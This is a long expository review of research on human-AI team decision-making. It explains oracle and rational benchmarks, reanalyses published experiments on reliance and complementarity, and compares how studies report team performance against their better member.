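Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. One was the experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. It comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), which used 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones. Lai and Tan trained a simple classifier on 80 percent of the reviews and tested people on the other 320. Each participant judged 20 reviews with one type of help, and each condition had 80 participants.

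| Help from the AI | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Verdict only | 61.9% |
| Verdict and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The people who saw the AI's verdicts never gave a first answer, so how they would have done alone must be estimated from the unassisted group. That group was right 51.1 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing would be. If its right answers were unrelated to the AI's errors, an oracle that chose the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it would have scored 87 + 13 × 0.511 = 93.6 percent. Nearly all of its 6.6-point lead over the AI would have come from lucky guesses.

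The reanalysis found that even the rational benchmark was only slightly above the AI's score. Every team scored below the AI, and so did the ideal decision-maker when it was restricted to following the AI as often as the team did. People could have avoided most of their losses by always accepting the AI's verdict. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity.

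Stating the AI's accuracy helped more than highlighting words. Under the framework, the difference seems to come from discrimination loss, which was lower when people knew the accuracy, while reliance losses were similar. Guo and colleagues suggest that the statement helped people distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. That explanation is doubtful, because the statement was the same for every review and so could not help them spot any particular error. Lai and Tan did find that people who were told the accuracy followed right verdicts significantly more often than wrong ones. But the only other condition in which they found a significant difference was one where the software highlighted words at random.

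### LSAT questions: the right rate on the wrong cases

The second experiment gave people a more useful partner. Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In the part that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants answered 20 LSAT questions with four options each. An older language model was right on 65 percent of them, and unassisted people in a pilot study on 67 percent. About 100 people worked in each condition. One group had no help. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, either without an explanation or with one of three kinds:

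- an argument for the AI's answer
- arguments for its two most likely answers
- a second argument only when its confidence was low

An expert wrote these arguments because the researchers found no automatic method that could produce reasonable ones.

All the assisted groups were more accurate than both the AI and the unassisted people. People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were 20.1 percent more accurate, in relative terms, than people without help. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy significantly. An argument for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations caused over-reliance.

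The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their accuracy very little. Most of the lost accuracy came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions.

A team that follows the AI too often loses little accuracy if the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right in the extra cases. If each has a 50 percent chance of being right on a question, choosing either answer gives the same expected score. A team that always follows the AI on such questions will therefore be as accurate on average as one that never does, though their rates of reliance may be very different.

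Guo and colleagues recommend that explanations help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, instead of raising or lowering their overall trust in it. They also conclude that the teams could have improved considerably, since they had gained only a small part of what the ideal decision-maker could.

### Re-arrest: predicting an uncertain event

The third experiment comes from *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021). Its 531 participants, recruited online, each saw descriptions of 40 offenders from Pennsylvania. For each offender, they estimated the probability of re-arrest within three years and gave a yes/no prediction. They practised on 14 cases with feedback, then judged 25 with an AI's help and no feedback. Half answered before seeing the AI's estimate, and the other half saw it immediately.

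The AI's yes/no predictions were right about 66 percent of the time, and three other kinds of model did about equally well. The hindsight oracle is especially unrealistic in this task. Whenever a person and the AI make opposite predictions, the oracle always picks the correct one, even though much of what decides whether someone is re-arrested may not appear in the description.

Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that seeing the AI's estimate first pulled people towards it. People who answered before seeing the estimate ended up closer to the AI's probabilities than those who saw it first, and overall performance was almost the same in both groups. Participants used probabilities inconsistently, often predicting re-arrest when they had put its chance well below 50 percent. They predicted re-arrest for 59 percent of offenders, but only 42 percent were re-arrested. They spent a median of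 10 seconds on each case.

In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues report that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore help people rely on the AI at a better rate without helping them choose the right cases. In the appendix, they repeat the analysis with a more cautious estimate but attribute the improvement in reliance loss to the other group. They also describe the two analyses as agreeing, so one of these statements is probably a slip. Until they clear it up, the experiment is weak evidence for either order.

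They also conclude that people did better when estimating probabilities than when making yes/no predictions. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. Each answer scored 1 minus the squared error, with re-arrest counted as 1 and no re-arrest as 0. Someone who answers 50 percent for every offender scores 0.75, while the AI's yes/no predictions, which are right 66 percent of the time, score only 0.66. Better evidence for their conclusion is that people's probability estimates improved with the AI's help, while their yes/no predictions were about as accurate as those of people working alone.

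### Estimating what the team could have known

The rational benchmark is easy to calculate when the same situation comes up many times. If the two kinds of question in the example came up thousands of times, a researcher could count how often each member was right on each kind. In real experiments, each hotel review or offender's profile is different, so researchers have no repeated cases from which to estimate the chance that each member is right.

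Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower estimate to deal with this. The upper estimate treats the experiment's data as a complete description of the world. If a review appears once and the AI misjudged it, the AI counts as always wrong about reviews with exactly that text. Every probability becomes 0 or 1, so the supposedly ideal decision-maker is again the hindsight oracle. The main results for all three experiments use the upper estimate.

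In the example with 100 disagreements, the upper estimate of the rational benchmark would be 100 instead of 76. An oracle that had to follow the AI 80 times would follow it on the 60 questions where it is right and on 20 where it is wrong, and get 80 right. The calculation would then attribute 20 lost answers to the wrong rate of reliance and 24 to poor discrimination. All 44 would look avoidable, although 24 of them were unavoidable because the actual benchmark is 76.

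Having many participants doesn't solve the problem. When 100 people answer the same 20 LSAT questions, each question appears in the data 100 times with the same correct answer. Anyone who learns from the data that the answer to question 7 is C can settle every disagreement about that question, but real participants had no such data.

For the lower estimate, Guo and colleagues group similar cases and find which team member does better in each group. Grouping discards some information, so an ideal decision-maker should do at least this well. But if the groups are too small, the problem returns, so they choose the groups using one part of the data and check the result on another. All the responses to a question need to stay in the same part. Otherwise, the correct answer to a question used in the check could already have influenced the choice of groups.

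They report that the lower estimate led to the same conclusions, including that there was considerable room for improvement on the LSAT questions and that discrimination was the main source of loss. This makes those conclusions more credible, but the main results are still not a good guide to how many lost answers people could have avoided.

Hindsight can inflate an estimate by several points even when researchers have many samples. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), an oracle chose how many answers a small language model should generate for each science problem before taking a majority vote. The oracle scored 14 points higher than a single answer with one model and 17 points higher with another. When the researchers used half of the samples to choose the number of answers and the other half to score that choice, these gains shrank by 2.2 and 2.6 points. They estimated the achievable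 gain at about 10 to 12 points for the first model and 11 to 14 for the second.

### How much of the available information teams use

In a later paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) replace the groups of similar cases with a statistical model. They train it to predict the truth from the available information, then calculate how well someone could do by acting on its predictions. They advise testing the model on data it has not seen, for the same reason as before.

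One analysis applied the approach to a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, with and without an AI. The available information consisted of the people's answers, the AI's predictions and seven features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the total value of this information. People's answers contained about 15 percent when they worked alone and only about 30 percent when they had the AI's help. Because they had seen the AI's much more informative predictions before answering, they could have avoided part of their loss without learning anything new. The total leaves out anything in the videos that the seven features missed, so the true shares may be even lower.

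The same paper tested whether such estimates predict which AI will help people more. In an experiment, 421 people estimated house prices with help from one of two almost equally accurate AIs. One AI used two features that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret, so it had more to add to what people already knew. People's average error fell by 6.2 percentage points with this AI and 6.0 with the other. When explanations highlighted where the AI had new information, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. The estimate ranked the AIs correctly in both cases, although the difference was only 0.2 points without the highlighting.

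People can waste good advice by counting the same evidence twice. A doctor may see a worrying test result, then treat an AI's warning as a second reason for concern when the AI based it on the same test. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model this mistake. They write the effect of advice as

$$\text{benefit} = \text{value of the new information} - \text{penalty for using it badly}.$$

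In their model, whether the AI's advice helps depends on how much its information overlaps with the person's. If the overlap is small, even people who double-count the shared information benefit from the advice. With more overlap, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a stronger AI makes up for the accuracy lost to double-counting. When the overlap is large, either the person or the AI should decide alone. A doctor who knew what the AI had taken into account could avoid this loss.

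### When a better rule does not exist, and when nobody has found it

Another way to estimate the avoidable part is to train a selector and measure how much of the shortfall it recovers. Shihab and colleagues tested eight language models on four sets of questions, where the oracle scored between 9.7 and 30.7 points above the best single model. The best selector that used only the question closed between 7.5 and 14.4 percent of that gap. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 methods and finds that many of them level off at about the same accuracy, far below the oracle. More training data and larger models help only a little.

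A selector's failure does not prove that the information was missing, as Shihab and colleagues stress, because the method may have been too weak to find it. Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model*, tried to distinguish these explanations using five models that predicted which students would drop out of a course. An oracle scored 9.7 points above the best single model on average, but none of the trained selectors beat that model. In the main test, the selectors scored about 74.8 percent and the best single model 76.2 percent.

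Crosse and colleagues then compared students whose records looked alike. Only 39 percent of a student's closest matches had the same best model as that student. Three learning methods reached about the same accuracy, and adding 28 features of student behaviour to the models' own predictions made almost no difference. They conclude that better training would probably not help, because the recorded data do not clearly show which model to choose, though new kinds of data might help.

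A person deciding whether to take an AI's advice usually has more information than these selectors, because they can read both answers, compare the reasons and check a doubtful step. *The Routing Plateau* suggests giving selectors similar information, such as the beginning of each model's attempt. A poor result for a selector that sees only the question is therefore weak evidence of what a careful person could achieve.

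### Why researchers still use the oracle

Calculating the oracle benchmark takes only an answer key and a record of who was right, so two researchers with the same data will get the same result. For the rational benchmark, they must decide which information counts as available, how to group the cases and which model to train, and different choices give different results.

The oracle is also a true ceiling for any team that has to submit one of the two answers. An estimate of the rational benchmark, by contrast, can be too low, so a team that notices a clue the researcher left out may appear to outperform an ideal decision-maker. If the oracle scores barely higher than the better member, no explanation, warning label or training could produce much complementarity through better selection.

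A large gap is harder to interpret, but research on human groups gives some idea of when a team could close it. Lorge and Solomon's formula assumes that a group succeeds whenever one member has the right answer. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied when this happens and found that it depends on whether the member can show the others that the answer is right. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, set out four conditions:

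- The group agrees on a system for judging answers, such as the rules of algebra.
- It has enough information to solve the problem.
- The members who are wrong know enough to recognise the right answer when they see it.
- The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Mathematical problems often meet these conditions, and when they do, one member with the correct answer is usually enough for the group to accept it. On questions about vocabulary or general knowledge, a second member usually has to support the correct answer before the group accepts it.

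By this standard, a person and an AI could come close to the oracle on a maths problem, where the person can check each step of a proof. An LSAT question is harder, because a fluent argument for a wrong option can look as good as one for the right option. When the task is to judge whether a hotel review is fake or to predict re-arrest, neither member can prove their answer is right at the time of the decision. Nor can a second correct member back up the first, because when two members disagree, at most one of them is correct.

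## How a team can beat the benchmark

Best possible performance is a ceiling only for a team that must submit one of its two original answers. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) reserve the word "reliance" for decisions of this kind. They point out that when a person and an AI can exchange information, the final answer may differ from both original answers. The oracle cannot choose such an answer, so a team that finds one can do better than the oracle.

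### Three ways past the oracle

- *Averaging two estimates.* Suppose a jar holds 856 jellybeans, the person guesses 600 and the AI guesses 1,000. The oracle submits 1,000, which is off by 144. The average of the two guesses is 800, which is off by only 56.
- *Reaching a third answer.* Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, imagine a radiologist who diagnoses a malignant tumour while an AI finds no tumour. After seeing which parts of the scan mattered to the AI, the radiologist may realise that the tumour is benign.
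- *Joining partial answers.* Suppose a program has two bugs, and the person fixes one while the AI fixes the other. Both versions still crash, so the oracle has no working program to choose. Someone who combines the two fixes does.

Yes/no questions leave much less room for this, because the team can beat the oracle only by rejecting an answer its members agreed on.

### When averaging beats picking

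Averaging works well when the two estimates lie on opposite sides of the truth, which researchers call *bracketing*. The person's guess of 600 is 256 too low and the AI's guess of 1,000 is 144 too high, so the errors partly cancel.

Bracketing alone is not enough to beat the oracle. If the smaller error is *S* and the larger is *L*, the average of two bracketing estimates is off by (*L* − *S*)/2. This is less than *S* only when

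$$L < 3S.$$

If the AI had guessed 900, its error would have been 44, and the average would have been 750, with an error of 106. The average also can't beat the closer estimate when both estimates are on the same side of the truth, because it lies between them.

A real team doesn't know which estimate is closer, so it should also compare averaging with picking at random:

| Estimates (true count 856) | Oracle's error | Error of the average | Expected error of a random pick |
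|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 1,000 | 144 | 56 | 200 |
| 600 and 700 | 156 | 206 | 206 |

Averaging the two estimates is never worse in expectation than picking one at random, and it is better whenever the true value lies between them. Picking one estimate is better than averaging only if the team is good at recognising which is closer.

Suppose the two members are equally accurate, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero with the same spread. Averaging their estimates then lowers the mean absolute error by 29 percent compared with using one member's estimates, and the oracle, which always picks the closer estimate, lowers it by 41 percent. A team that picks one estimate for each question would have to pick the closer one about 85 percent of the time to do as well as averaging. The average beats the oracle on about 30 percent of individual questions, but not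 overall. For the average to beat the oracle over a whole set of questions, the two estimates would have to fall on opposite sides of the truth more often than chance, for example because one member tends to guess low and the other high.

The team could also follow its more accurate member every time. If neither member has a consistent bias, averaging gives a lower mean squared error than the better member when

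$$\frac{\text{spread of the weaker member's errors}}{\text{spread of the better member's errors}} < \sqrt{\rho^2+3}-\rho,$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors and the spread is the standard deviation.

| Correlation between errors | Averaging wins if the weaker member's spread is less than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 times the better member's |
| 0.22 | 1.53 times |
| 0.50 | 1.30 times |
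| 0.96 | 1.02 times |

Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.22 for predictions of social science experiments, which is low enough that averaging can help even when one member is clearly weaker. For forecasts of future events, they found a correlation of 0.96, so averaging can improve accuracy very little.

In larger groups, more of the individual errors can cancel out. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) recounts Francis Galton's study of about 800 people who guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. The paper finds that the median generally works better than the average, but the two are equal when there are only two estimates.

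Combining more estimates does not cancel an error that all of them share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested this with language models that grade text. The average grade from five models was closer to human grades than a single model's was, but it was converging on an error that the models had in common. For the same reason, an AI that tends to guess high, even if not especially accurate, would be a useful partner for people who tend to guess low, as they did with the jars.

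Discussion can improve on averaging. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three AI models estimated measurable quantities from pictures, first separately and then by consensus. The consensus was more accurate than the average of the separate estimates. This comparison does not show whether the consensus was also more accurate than the closest separate estimate, as it must be to beat the oracle.

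### Separating the gain from choosing and from collaborating

Hemmer and colleagues measure a team's improvement over its better member. They call the possible improvement *complementarity potential* and the improvement the team achieves the *complementarity effect*. They divide the potential into an *inherent* part, which the team could get by choosing the more accurate of the human's and the AI's answers to each question, and a *collaborative* part, which would require an answer better than both.

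For each question, let ℓ<sub>B</sub> be the error of the member who is better overall, ℓ<sub>O</sub> the error of the other member and ℓ<sub>T</sub> the team's error. Averaged over all questions, the potential is

$$\underbrace{\ell_B}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\max(0,\ \ell_B-\ell_O)}_{\text{inherent}} + \underbrace{\min(\ell_B,\ \ell_O)}_{\text{collaborative}}.$$

The effect is the average of ℓ<sub>B</sub> − ℓ<sub>T</sub>. Hemmer and colleagues define its two parts case by case, which is equivalent to averaging

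$$\text{inherent effect} = \max\big(0,\ \ell_B-\max(\ell_O,\ell_T)\big),$$

$$\text{collaborative effect} = \max\big(0,\ \min(\ell_B,\ell_O)-\ell_T\big) - \max(0,\ \ell_T-\ell_B).$$

When answers are either right or wrong, the inherent potential is the headroom, and the collaborative potential is the share of questions that both members get wrong.

Hemmer and colleagues illustrate the framework with 25 decisions. The AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including five that both get wrong. The team gets nine wrong.

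| | Inherent | Collaborative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Effect | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The team used the person's right answer on three of the eight questions where only the person had it. It also solved three of the five questions that both members had missed, but got two questions wrong that the AI had right. The collaborative effect is therefore 3 − 2 = 1. The team got 16 questions right and the oracle would have got 20, so solving some questions the oracle would have missed did not make up for the members' right answers that the team failed to use.

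The word "collaborative" can mislead, because a team can produce a collaborative effect without exchanging any information. In the jellybean example, if the AI is the better member overall, simply averaging the two estimates produces a collaborative effect of 144 − 56 = 88 beans.

The collaborative effect also absorbs some failures of reliance. If the AI is the better member, the eight patterns of right and wrong answers give

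$$\text{inherent effect} = P(101),$$

$$\text{collaborative effect} = P(001)-P(010)-P(110).$$

Rejecting useful advice (pattern 010) lowers the collaborative effect. Accepting harmful advice (pattern 100) leaves some of the inherent potential unused. A negative collaborative effect may therefore mean only that people ignored the AI too often, and they may still have found new answers in some cases.

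### House prices with and without a photograph

Hemmer and colleagues ran two experiments to test what gives a team more potential. In one, people estimated the listing prices of 15 houses, first alone and then by adjusting an AI's prediction. The AI had learned from data on each house's street, city, size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. All 101 participants saw the same data, and 48 of them also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have.

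| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Oracle | $120,085 | $101,110 |

The photographs made people more accurate and gave them information they could use to correct the AI. Teams with photographs beat the AI by $15,071, a significant improvement. Teams without them beat it by $2,985, which was not significant.

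| Part of the improvement | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Inherent effect | $14,468 | $27,860 |
| Collaborative effect | −$11,483 | −$12,789 |

People who saw the photographs had more inherent potential and used a larger share of it, 45 percent compared with 34 percent. But the collaborative effect was negative in both groups, because the cases where people made the AI's estimate worse outweighed the cases where they improved on both their own estimate and the AI's. Both groups remained far from the oracle, and the photographs increased the distance from about $40,000 to $47,000 because they lowered the oracle's error more than the team's.

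On three of the 15 houses, the teams' average error was smaller than both the people's and the AI's. Hemmer and colleagues take this as proof that interaction can produce better answers than either member had. That interpretation is generous for a numerical task, because someone whose estimate is too low can move partway towards an AI estimate that is too high and end up more accurate than both original estimates, without having learned anything about the house.

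### Image classification with two AI models

The other experiment tested whether an AI helps more if its mistakes differ from people's. Participants sorted 15 distorted images into 16 categories, such as aeroplane, dog and car. Of the 144 participants, 76 worked with a standard AI and 68 worked with a "complementary" AI trained to do well on images that people found hard. Each model misclassified four of the 15 images.

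| Error rate or effect | Standard AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| AI alone | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Team | 24.7% | 14.6% |
| Oracle | 20.3% | 1.9% |
| Inherent potential | 6.4 points | 24.8 points |
| Inherent effect | 3.7 points | 22.0 points |
| Collaborative effect | −1.8 points | −9.9 points |

Both teams were significantly better than their AI, but the complementary AI helped far more. People's first answers were right 93 percent of the time when the complementary AI was wrong, compared with 24 percent when the standard AI was wrong. People seem to have recognised the complementary AI's mistakes easily, since they realised 89 percent of the inherent potential.

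The 89 percent suggests that people tended to rely on themselves when the AI was wrong. Hemmer and colleagues also interpret it as a sign that people tended to follow the AI when it was right, but the figure does not support that. Because the AI was the better member, the realised share of the inherent potential is the same as relative self-reliance, the rate at which people keep a right answer when the AI is wrong. The collaborative effect of −9.9 points reflects how they treated useful advice. People were wrong and the complementary AI was right in about 28 percent of cases, so they probably rejected more than a third of its useful advice.

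The more accurate team therefore had the larger shortfall, about 13 points compared with 4. Its accuracy was 10 points higher than the other team's, but its benchmark was 18 points higher.

The choice of images limits how far this result applies. The researchers picked 15 images on which the complementary AI and the standard AI were equally accurate but made different errors. On the full test set, the complementary AI was wrong 33.75 percent of the time and the standard AI 26.66 percent. The experiment shows that different errors are valuable when overall accuracy is the same, but not that they make up for a seven-point loss in accuracy.

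Participants also found the right category for three images after they and the AI had both been wrong. With 16 categories to choose from, seeing a different answer from the AI may have been enough to make them look again and choose a third.

### A quiz in which teams narrowly beat the benchmark

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of experts who could discuss their answers. Its two quiz tournaments involved 16 AI agents and 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each round or game, teams chose two agents as partners. The agents ranged from 30 to 80 percent accurate and used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

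In the part of the game that measured reliance, the players agreed on a first answer before seeing each agent's answer, confidence and explanation. They could then keep their answer, adopt an agent's or give a new one. The writers had tried to make the questions difficult for both people and AI.

| Answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.6% |
| One of the two agents, chosen at random | 59.2% |
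| Oracle choosing between the two agents | 77.5% |
| Oracle choosing among the players' answer and both agents' | 80.5% |
| Team's final answer | 81.4% |

Gor and colleagues emphasise that the teams beat an oracle that chose between their AI agents. This oracle left out the players' own answer, so beating it does not show that a team beat the full benchmark. The full benchmark is the 80.5 percent of questions that the players or at least one agent answered correctly. The teams beat that too, but only by 0.9 percentage points.

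Such a small lead could be luck. The teams gave 1,440 final answers, so 0.9 points is about 13 answers. Gor and colleagues report that teams reached the right answer in 5.5 percent of cases where nobody had it at first. They do not make clear what this is a percentage of, but a share of all questions fits their other figures best. On that reading, the teams would have given about 79 right answers where the oracle would have been wrong, and about 66 wrong answers where it would have been right. A 95 percent interval for the lead would then run from about −0.7 to 2.5 points, even before allowing for all the answers coming from the same nine teams.

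The benchmark may also be too low, for several reasons:

- The players' first answer earned no points, so they had less reason to work hard on it.
- The researchers recorded one first answer per team. If a player knew the right answer but the team chose another, the benchmark did not count it.
- An agent's explanation sometimes contained the right answer even though the agent submitted a wrong one. The benchmark did not count these either.

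Some of the answers that seemed new were therefore probably available from the start. Grading may also have affected the result. In the preprint, Gor and colleagues describe using an automatic tool to grade the agents' answers, and the teams scored 81.7 percent against a benchmark of 81.2 percent. With a gap this small, a few disputed answers could change which score is higher.

The teams came this close to the benchmark partly because they used their agents well. They kept 98.0 percent of their right answers and adopted a correct AI answer 94.4 percent of the time when they needed one. Teams gave agreement between the agents as their reason in 54.8 percent of the cases where they revised an answer with AI help, and those revisions were always right. But an agent that agreed with the players could also mislead them. When one agent repeated the players' wrong answer and the other had the right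 one, teams failed to switch 60.7 percent of the time.

### Essays, code and other open-ended work

An essay has no answer key, so researchers can score its quality instead of marking it right or wrong. The person and the AI each write a draft, and the oracle submits whichever scores higher. But this changes what the benchmark means, because the result depends on who does the scoring.

Judges often disagree about open-ended work. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), three people who evaluated the work of AI agents disagreed often enough for the researchers to call a single human evaluation unreliable. AI judges do not solve the problem. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that they matched a human panel's ranking of scientific proposals less well than individual reviewers did. Some gave scores close to the panel's average but ranked the proposals differently. An oracle that has to pick the better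 draft needs that ranking to be right.

Random variation in the scores also raises the benchmark. Suppose two essays are equally good, but a judge's marks out of 100 vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The higher mark will be about 2.8 points too high on average, so the oracle appears to gain 2.8 points by choosing between equally good essays. Researchers can avoid this by having one group of judges choose the better essay and another group score it.

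An AI judge can also overstate how much a team could gain by choosing the better draft if it exaggerates differences in quality. In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of executive decisions, an AI judge scored the best models higher than people did and the worst models lower.

Even if a perfect judge scored the drafts, a team could produce an essay that scores higher than both the writer's draft and the AI's. The writer can take the AI's structure, keep their own examples and cut the weak paragraphs from both. The writer may also never write a full draft alone. If they ask the AI for an outline, edit it and then ask for criticism, there is no first answer to compare with the final essay, and the AI's contribution depends on what the writer asked for.

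Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 review of more than 100 studies that is consistent with this. In prediction tasks, human-AI teams did significantly worse on average than their better member. In creative tasks, such as producing text or images, the average effect was positive. These results concern complementarity, though, and don't show whether teams beat the better of two finished drafts.

Code is easier to score because programmers can run tests, but the benchmark still depends on what counts as one answer. Suppose a program has to pass ten tests. The person's version passes tests 1 to 6, the AI's version passes tests 4 to 9, and the team merges them into a program that passes eight.

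| How the researcher scores the programs | Oracle | Team |
|---|---|---|
| A program is right only if it passes all ten tests | 0% | 0% |
| The oracle picks the program that passes more tests | 60% | 80% |
| The oracle picks the better program separately for each test | 90% | 80% |

The same program equals the benchmark, beats it by 20 points or misses it by 10, depending on how the benchmark is calculated. Scoring each test separately counts every test that either version passes, but the resulting target may be impossible to reach. The code that passes test 2 in one version may conflict with the code that passes test 8 in the other, so combining them into a program that passes all nine may not be possible.

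## Which figures to report when comparing teams

The same results can look like a success or a failure depending on which figures are reported, even when every answer is plainly right or wrong. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 21 medical professionals interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The professionals were right 59.3 percent of the time alone and 66.4 percent with advice. The AI was right 70.0 percent of the time, and best possible performance was 79.9 percent.

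| Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|
| Gain over the unaided person | +7.1 points |
| Gain over the better member | −3.6 points |
| Shortfall | 13.5 points |
| Capture rate | −36% |

The advice helped the professionals, but the team was still less accurate than its better member, the AI alone, so the capture rate is negative.

Which figure to report depends on the decision. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital needs to know whether doctors are more accurate with the AI than without it. If the hospital could use the AI by itself, the relevant figure is the team's gain over its better member. The shortfall and the capture rate are more useful to designers, who want to know how many more correct answers the team could reach by working together differently.

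### When the less accurate team has the smaller shortfall

Suppose a company tests two versions of an advice tool, using the same AI and the same 100 questions. In the plain version, people answer alone and then see the AI's answer. In the hint version, they read a hint based on the AI's reasoning before giving their first answer.

| | Plain version | Hint version |
|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 60 | 50 |
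| AI's answers right | 70 | 70 |
| Both right | 40 | 46 |
| Best possible performance | 90 | 74 |
| **Final answers right** | **76** | **72** |
| Gain over first answers | 16 | 22 |
| Gain over the AI | 6 | 2 |
| Shortfall | 14 | 2 |
| Capture rate | 30% | 50% |

The hint version has the larger gain over first answers, the smaller shortfall and the higher capture rate, but its teams get four fewer questions right. The hint made people's first answers agree with the AI's more often. On the 30 questions that the AI got wrong, people's first answers were right 20 times without the hint and 4 times with it. The shortfall is smaller with the hint because teams had 16 fewer right answers to use on those questions.

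Researchers can avoid this mistake by calculating best possible performance once, from people who saw no hint, and using it for both versions. The hint version then falls 18 points short of the 90 percent benchmark and captures 10 percent of the headroom. If the two versions use different AIs, they have no common benchmark, and it is safer to choose between them by team accuracy.

### How teams compare with their better member

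Most of the large-scale evidence concerns the first two yardsticks. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so they converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone.

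The result depended strongly on who was better alone. Teams beat their better member by 0.46 when that was the human and fell 0.54 short when it was the AI. Two tasks from a single paper, which used the same interface and equally accurate AIs, show the contrast:

| Task | People | AI | Team | Gain over people | Gain over better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
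| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the same pattern can appear when people's judgment does not change. Suppose people are right 80 percent of the time, reject 80 percent of harmful advice and reject 40 percent of useful advice. With an AI that is also right 80 percent of the time, they might receive harmful advice on 10 percent of questions and useful advice on another 10 percent. Compared with always following the AI, the team gains 8 points by rejecting harmful advice and loses 4 by rejecting useful advice. It therefore scores 84 percent, which is higher than either member alone.

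If the AI were instead right 92 percent of the time, harmful advice would fall to 4 percent of questions and useful advice would rise to 16 percent. With the same habits, the team would score 92 + 3.2 − 6.4 = 88.8 percent. That is almost 5 points higher than before, but the team would now be less accurate than its better member, when previously it was more accurate.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, finds a similar result for newer systems. Its AI agents search for experiments on generative AI, decide which qualify and extract the results. By October 26, 2026, they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Leaving out unusual experiments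 reduced this gap to 0.20.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9 percent, included a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can show that the AI helped people, but not whether people and the AI together did better than the AI alone. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors probably remain in the data.

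These averages may underestimate what people could achieve with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the first review and found that most experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with complementarity in studies that gave such feedback, and with losses in studies that did not. Because this compares different studies, something other than feedback may explain the difference.

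Because both reviews combine average scores, they set only a minimum for the shortfall.

### What a team needs to beat both members

Campagner and colleagues work out which of the eight patterns of right and wrong answers decide whether a team shows complementarity. Counting the patterns gives

$$\text{team} - \text{AI} = P(101)-P(010)-\big[P(110)-P(001)\big],$$

$$\text{team} - \text{person} = P(011)-P(100)-\big[P(110)-P(001)\big].$$

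Both differences have to be positive. If the team always keeps an answer its members agree on, the bracketed terms are zero and two conditions remain. *Human correction*, *P*(101) > *P*(010), means that when people overrule the AI, they are right more often than wrong. *Algorithmic correction*, *P*(011) > *P*(100), means that when people switch to the AI's answer, they correct a mistake more often than they introduce one.

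The researchers checked these conditions against seven sets of clinical data, including the ECG study. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and decided again. The AI was real in the X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated in the others. The published counts give these results:

| Clinical task | People | AI | Team | Oracle | Gain over better member | Shortfall | Capture rate |
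|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 94.6% | −3.0 | 17.4 | −21% |
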